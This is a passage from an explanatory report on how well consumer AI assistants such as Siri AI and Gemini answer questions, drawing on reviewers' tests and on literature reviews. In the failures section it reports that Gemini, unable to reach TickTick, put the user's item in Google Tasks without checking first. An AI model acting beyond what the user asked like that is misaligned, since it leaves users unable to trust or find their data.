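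Only one question, about travelling from Times Square to Coney Island by public transport, clearly requires facts that change. Gemini named the direct subway lines, estimated the journey at 50 to 60 minutes and gave the fare as $3.00. An assistant with an out-of-date fare could still get the other two parts right. The set is a better test of solving familiar puzzles than of finding and combining information, which is what most people need an assistant to do.

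### Questions about the user's own life

Reviewers were most impressed by answers to questions about their own emails, messages and photos. No public test includes these questions because the answers are in personal data, and many of them are complex or inferential. In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, Pogue (2026) asked for the name of the barbecue restaurant from his family's last visit to Austin. Siri AI named Terry Black's from Pogue's photos of the city, and Pogue later found the picture. Siri AI had to pick out the right trip and identify a restaurant from a photo.

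Siri AI also combined facts from maps and personal data. Pogue asked how long the drive from home to Providence would take with a stop in Middletown. Siri AI gave 3 hours 9 minutes to Middletown and 1 hour 47 minutes from there to Providence, and correctly added them to get 4 hours 56 minutes. Several American states have a Middletown, but the reply specified Connecticut, so Pogue could tell which one it had used.

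Podfeet asked whether they had ever donated to an app called Blip. Siri AI replied that they had, citing a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder from the same week. Podfeet also asked when Apple would deliver a device they had ordered. Siri AI replied that the order was for collection from a shop, not delivery, and gave the date and time.

Gemini did worse on a test of this kind in June. Bhutani asked both assistants to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended by text message, check whether it would be open, and draft a message to arrange lunch. Siri AI did all three. Gemini had no trouble with the opening hours, but it couldn't find the text message, even though Bhutani had given it access to messages, or a test invitation sent by email. These failures involved finding private information, so they aren't evidence that Gemini is bad at reasoning or web search.

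Siri AI impressed both Bhutani and Singh, who write for Android Authority, a site about Google's phone software. Singh had expected Gemini to win easily because of Google's head start. Their praise is therefore a little more convincing than the same praise from a writer who mainly covers Apple.

But these results are almost impossible for anyone else to check, because nobody else has Pogue's emails and only Pogue knows whether the answers were right. A tester could avoid this problem by filling an invented person's email account, calendar and photo library with prepared material and loading it all onto both phones. Other testers could then repeat the questions with the same data.

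### What went wrong

Several failures involved a condition that the user hadn't stated. In Austin, Pogue asked for "the closest food of any kind", and Siri AI gave directions to a Farmer's Fridge about 450 feet away, which turned out to be a vending machine inside a locked federal building. The answer met every condition in the question, and a grader working from a map would have accepted it, but Pogue also wanted to be able to get in.

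Siri AI also told Pogue that the library had no photos of Pogue with Apple's Tim Cook, although there was one. Pogue attributes the error to the library having no name attached to Cook's face. A request for photos taken at Apple Park, the company's headquarters, then found the photo. The first reply was worse than a refusal, because someone who didn't remember the photo would have believed it didn't exist.

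In *Siri AI Hands On*, Siri AI made a different kind of error by misidentifying a location. The reviewer photographed a foggy path near the Golden Gate Bridge, and Siri AI gave the history of a tunnel of cypress trees at Point Reyes, further up the coast. It had recognised the type of tree but matched it to the more famous place. Watson's designers had struggled with the same tendency to favour well-known candidate answers.

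Gemini couldn't add an item to the to-do app TickTick when Singh asked, so it put the item in Google Tasks without checking first. A user who didn't look at the reply might never see the item again. Siri AI handled TickTick without difficulty.

Siri AI handled some requests inconsistently. Podfeet often asked it to set a reminder during a walk, and it usually did, but sometimes it required them to unlock the phone first, and Podfeet could find no pattern. It also usually sent messages through the app Telegram but had begun to reply occasionally that it couldn't send "a Telegram". Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* repeated some of Apple's early demonstrations. A request to book a restaurant table produced different responses on different attempts, but a request for a romantic Italian restaurant near the office, which the old Siri had never handled correctly, worked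 perfectly.

The old Siri could be inconsistent too. In 2025, the blogger John Gruber asked it the same question four times and got four different wrong answers, according to MacRumors. As with the news audits, a reviewer who tries each request only once will miss this inconsistency.

Slow responses were another common complaint. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called the new Siri "really capable" but found that it took several seconds to pause audio. Podfeet waited five to ten seconds for it to start opening a garage door. These delays involved commands rather than questions, but they suggest that replacing the old system made Siri worse at some simple tasks.

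In a July review quoted on Michael Tsai's blog (2026), the reviewer describes spending the first couple of weeks trying to use Siri AI in place of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer decided that this was the wrong approach and that the leading companies' models were "in a completely different league", but still called Siri AI "dramatically better" than the old Siri at ordinary requests. This is one person's judgement of an unfinished version, but it suggests that success with emails and reminders shouldn't be treated as evidence of success with hard problems.

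### Why the reviews don't give an accuracy rate

Ten questions are far too few to measure an assistant's accuracy. An assistant that gets a quarter of such questions wrong would answer all ten correctly about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Only six of Grabham's questions had checkable answers, and the same assistant would get all six right about 18% of the time. A tester would need to ask each assistant about 430 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 95% accuracy.

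Using an assistant for 48 hours isn't enough to measure its accuracy reliably, because that depends on the number and choice of questions rather than the time spent. A reviewer's requests over two days, even if there are dozens, tend to concern the same few emails and plans, so one missing connection can cause several failures. Reviewers also remember and write about striking results more than dull ones.

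Pogue's other test, of 125 requests, was large enough to be useful. If an assistant failed on 10% of 125 randomly chosen requests, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) reports a few failures, especially where Siri AI lacked connections to apps such as Health. But Pogue chose the requests, so they were not a random sample of what people ask. He also says the 24 hours in the published log were "deliberately picked" to show Siri AI's potential. Jones repeated requests from Apple's own presentation, which Apple had presumably chosen because they worked.

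Siri AI was also changing. Bhutani and Grabham used early test versions in June, and Bhutani warned that performance could be unpredictable. By the end of October, Apple had fixed one of the bugs podfeet had reported. *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026), a review from November, still reports inconsistent bugs, though it finds Siri AI better than before. A score from June would have been out of date by then, but a tester who reused the same questions could have measured the improvement against it.

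## The shortcomings that literature reviews report

Several published reviews of question answering research discuss Watson, Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. They cover far more systems than a single tester could try, but they do not appear to include original tests of these products. Their lists of shortcomings show which problems researchers found hard, but are weak evidence of how often a particular assistant fails.

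### How the reviews chose their material

*Survey on Challenges of Question Answering in the Semantic Web* (Höffner, Walter and colleagues, 2016) has the most systematic selection of publications. It reviews systems that answer from public databases similar to knowledge graphs. Höffner and colleagues applied fixed rules to the first 300 results from Google Scholar and 1,660 conference papers, which left 72 publications about 62 systems. The rules excluded Wolfram Alpha, partly because its makers had not published its code or algorithms. The survey includes Watson as an example of an industry project and describes its methods.

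In *Interactive Question Answering Systems*, Biancofiore, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024) review systems that can ask the user a question or hold a conversation, such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. They searched leading conferences and Google Scholar, followed up the reference lists of the papers they found, and put their full list online. Of the 42 evaluations they tabulate, 31 used only prepared datasets and the other 11 involved real users.

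Three shorter or broader overviews don't explain how they chose their material. *Question Answering over Curated and Open Web Sources* (Saha Roy, 2020) outlines a half-day tutorial on highlights of the previous three to four years. The datasets it lists include ComQA, which Saha Roy helped create and whose questions Bespoken asked the consumer assistants that year. *A Review of Question Answering Systems* (Ojokoh and Adebisi, 2019) classifies dozens of systems, including Watson. *A Brief Survey of Question Answering Systems* (Caballero, 2021) briefly introduces the field and presents Watson as a milestone.

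Literature reviews depend on published research, so they contain little about products whose makers publish few tests. *Question Answering Survey* (2021) cites Alexa, Siri and Google Home as signs of "notable performance improvement", but gives no supporting figure. In Stone Temple's 2019 test, every assistant also tested in 2018 had become less accurate.

### Which reviews name which shortcoming

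The table also includes two narrower reviews. *Retrieving and Reading* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) covers systems that find answers in text, and *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021) covers answering complex questions from databases.

| Shortcoming | Reviews that name it |
|---|---|
| Inference | Ojokoh and Adebisi; Caballero |
| "Why" and "how" questions | Höffner and colleagues; Ojokoh and Adebisi |
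| Questions with several conditions or facts | Höffner and colleagues; Saha Roy; Caballero; Lan and colleagues |
| Facts spread over several sources | Höffner and colleagues; Ojokoh and Adebisi; Saha Roy; Caballero |
| Moving to a new domain | Höffner and colleagues; Ojokoh and Adebisi; Biancofiore and colleagues |
| Ambiguity and clarifying questions | Höffner and colleagues; Ojokoh and Adebisi; Saha Roy; Biancofiore and colleagues |
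| Context across turns | Ojokoh and Adebisi; Saha Roy; Biancofiore and colleagues |
| Explanation of answers | Saha Roy; Caballero; Biancofiore and colleagues |
| Knowing when not to answer | Caballero; Biancofiore and colleagues |
| Different words for the same thing | Höffner and colleagues; Ojokoh and Adebisi; Saha Roy; Zhu and colleagues |
| Languages other than English | Höffner and colleagues; Ojokoh and Adebisi |

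Höffner and colleagues explain that two of these problems are hard to solve together because reducing one tends to increase the other. A system that matches words too literally won't connect "How big is NYC?" with a database entry for the population of New York. Looser matching finds that entry but also more wrong ones, and the user might have meant the city's area.

An assistant can resolve some ambiguity by asking the user. Biancofiore and colleagues give the example "When was Milan founded?", which could refer to the city or the football club. In another example, a user asks who founded Apple, hears three names, and then asks "When was he born?" The system should ask which founder the user means. If the next question is "When was it founded?", the system also has to keep track of the fact that the conversation is about Apple. Biancofiore and colleagues classify Google Assistant as conversational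 because users can ask any follow-up they like, but this classification doesn't show how often the feature works.

Höffner and colleagues reported that the database systems they reviewed could not answer "how" questions, because no database they knew of contained procedures. The closest system they found, KOMODO, returned a web page of instructions, such as how to assemble an Ikea bookcase, instead of writing an answer. Databases also had trouble with facts that change, since the basic format treats every stored fact as true regardless of time or place.

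Ojokoh and Adebisi use "advanced reasoning" to mean the ability to derive new facts from those in the sources. They write that yes-or-no questions need inference and common sense, and that answers to "What would happen if" questions are unreliable because there is no single right answer. They also say that systems built on handwritten language rules are hard to move to a new domain because developers have to rewrite the rules, whereas a statistical system can learn from new examples if there are enough of them. IBM's adaptation of Watson to TREC questions fits this account, though it needed new components as well as retraining.

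Researchers give less attention to explaining answers than to making them accurate. Saha Roy argues that seeing how a system reached its answer helps developers improve it and users trust it. But Biancofiore and colleagues sorted the literature by aim and found that most researchers were trying to improve performance, while far fewer studied trust and transparency.

Some reviews' lists of shortcomings barely cover knowing when not to answer. Höffner and colleagues' review, like others, drew on an earlier study by Cimiano and Minock, which listed eleven problems, including questions that the database lacks the information to answer. None of the seven headings in Höffner's review corresponds to that problem. Biancofiore and colleagues recognise that a system may return no answer, but they describe this as a point of failure, as they do a wrong answer. The two outcomes are very different for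 a user, who would have been much better served by a refusal than by Siri's false claim that the Eagles had won 33 Super Bowls.

Höffner's team left out speech recognition because they regarded it as a problem that affects question answering systems but falls outside question answering research. That division is sensible, but it excludes failures that smart speaker users experience as wrong answers, such as a misheard drug name.

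### Where the reviews agree because they share sources

Four of the reviews in the table list ambiguity as a problem, and four list facts spread over several sources. The reviews are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Ojokoh and Adebisi took their list of twelve issues from a 2001 research plan by Burger and colleagues, written ten years before Watson's television match. Höffner's team based their categories on Cimiano and Minock's 2010 study of questions people had asked a geography database. Both lists may still be valid, but neither was based on observed failures of Siri or Watson.

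Ojokoh and Adebisi also reused material from the 2016 review. Höffner's team had expanded the name of the system SWIP as "Semantic Web intercase using Pattern", where "intercase" is presumably a mistake for "interface". The 2019 review repeats the mistake in a sentence that cites SWIP's developers and not Höffner. The two reviews also describe the system PARALEX in nearly the same words, and give almost identical lists of techniques for analysing a question, this time with a citation. Where the two reviews agree, they should therefore count as little more than one source.

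Höffner's team did add their own evidence by counting how many publications addressed each problem. Of the 70 publications, 46 dealt with differences in wording and 42 with ambiguity, but only 12 with complex questions and four with facts spread over several databases. The team took the steady number of papers as a sign that none of the problems had been solved, but warned that the numbers were too small for firm conclusions. The counts measure researchers' interest more directly than difficulty, because a problem with four papers may be unusually hard, or few people may have worked on it.

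### Figures and claims without their test conditions

Caballero writes that Watson, "a deep learning QA system", beat the best *Jeopardy!* contestants, and that this took the field past human-level intelligence on one key test. Caballero cites *Building Watson*, by Ferrucci and colleagues, but that paper came out in 2010, before the match, so it can't report the result. Its main figure, a precision of about 85%, comes from tests without opponents or a buzzer.

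"Deep learning" is wrong too, because IBM ranked Watson's answers with a simpler statistical formula. The name of Watson's software, DeepQA, may have caused the confusion. *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020) makes the opposite mistake and calls Watson "a rules-based conversational agent". Ojokoh and Adebisi describe Watson as a system based on statistical learning, which is much closer to IBM's own account.

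Ojokoh and Adebisi state that 36.4% of errors in question answering systems come from misclassifying the question, citing a 2003 publication by Moldovan and colleagues. The figure is difficult to use because they don't name the system, the questions or its overall error rate. Out of 100 questions, 36.4% of errors would be about 18 questions for a system that gets 50 wrong, but fewer than four for one that gets 10 wrong. The figure also predates Watson and Siri, so it can't describe either. Ojokoh and Adebisi also rate the quality of open-domain answers as "not high", citing a 2010 book that predates Watson's match.

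Newer comparisons can also leave out the conditions on a result. Noever and McKee cite O'Leary's study as evidence that two early language-model assistants did at least as well as Watson on clues from the 2011 match. They do not mention that the finding of similar accuracy applied to the questions on which Watson had been confident.

Even a review that defines its terms can mislead readers who know those terms by other definitions. Caballero defines accuracy as the share of *answered* questions that a system gets right, which IBM called precision. By that definition, Alexa's accuracy in Stone Temple's 2017 test was 87%, although it fully answered only 18% of the questions.

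Caballero also recommends *mean reciprocal rank*, which gives a system 1 point if its top-ranked answer is right, 1/2 if the right answer is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and then averages the points. This is useful for a system that displays a list. For a spoken assistant, it can hide complete failure:

| Invented system | Mean reciprocal rank | Right answers spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Always ranks the right answer second | 0.5 | 0% |
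| Ranks it first half the time and otherwise never finds it | 0.5 | 50% |

Watson would have earned half a point for its most famous mistake, because Chicago was second on its list behind Toronto.

A system's score depends as much on the choice of dataset as on the formula. Caballero reports that 84% of the questions in WebQuestions, a widely used dataset, are simple, so a system could score 84% without answering any complex ones. Researchers later built a harder dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, but only 5% of its questions involve superlatives and 5% comparatives. A system that failed every question of one of these kinds would lower its score by only five points. In 2026 Saha and colleagues still found too few complex questions in the labelled datasets that researchers commonly use.

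### What language models removed from the list and added to it

Literature reviews have largely stopped listing simple factual questions as a shortcoming. In 2021, Lan and colleagues already described early work on them as a great success, but called results on complex questions "still far from satisfaction". Large language models now answer nearly all recent *Jeopardy!* clues correctly.

Differences in wording have also become less of an obstacle. Zhu and colleagues describe how newer search methods turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose a question becomes (0.9, 0.1), one passage becomes (0.8, 0.2) and another becomes (0.1, 0.9). The scores are:

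0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The first passage wins even if it shares no words with the question. Real systems use much longer lists of numbers.

The change was gradual. *DEXTER* (2024), a test of complex questions, found that word-matching methods were still highly competitive. The language models it tested did very badly without sources, and they had trouble combining tables with text even when given the right evidence. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

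"How" questions are still a problem, though in a different form. Current assistants readily write instructions, but the instructions may not work. Siri AI, for example, gave plausible advice on dictating a note with pauses, and it did not work. Ambiguity, facts spread over several documents and outdated information also remain problems. The news audits found outdated information even in assistants that could search the web.

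The main new shortcoming is *hallucination*, in which a language model makes a fluent but false statement. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) names it and "indecisiveness" as threats to reliability. Older systems also gave wrong answers, but they mostly copied text instead of writing it.

Wrong citations are the other new shortcoming, and they are now a research subject of their own. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) surveys research on text that language models write with supporting evidence, and *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) surveys ways of tracing where a model's output comes from. Both cite the same earlier survey of hallucination.

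*ChartLens* (2025) reviews three ways of attaching sources to an answer. A model can write the answer and its citations together, which often produces errors in both. It can search before writing, but what it learned in training may conflict with the pages it finds. Or it can write first, look for support afterwards, and correct the answer if necessary.

Checking an answer afterwards can also fail, because the system has to choose what to check and may choose something irrelevant. In one method, a language model turns its answer into questions and searches for evidence on each. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* shows a case where one of the three questions, "How tall is Mount Rainier?", had nothing to do with the answer. Evidence about the mountain's height could be accurate without supporting the claim the user wanted to check.

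The reviews of this period that include figures mostly cover narrow fields. Wu and colleagues' 2026 review of cancer decision-making covers Watson for Oncology and language models, but it also relies on other researchers' results. No general review seems to have assessed Siri AI, Gemini and Alexa+ as products yet.

*ResearchQA* (2025) is a test whose questions and grading criteria come from survey articles in 75 academic fields. It compared 18 systems, including "deep research" systems that search at length before writing a report. The best system won 82% of its comparisons with the runner-up, but it fully met fewer than 11% of the criteria about citations, 48% of those about limitations and 49% of those about comparisons. An answer could fail a citation criterion by leaving out a required work, so the citation figure does not measure how many references were false. The questions were far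 more scholarly than most questions people ask phone assistants.
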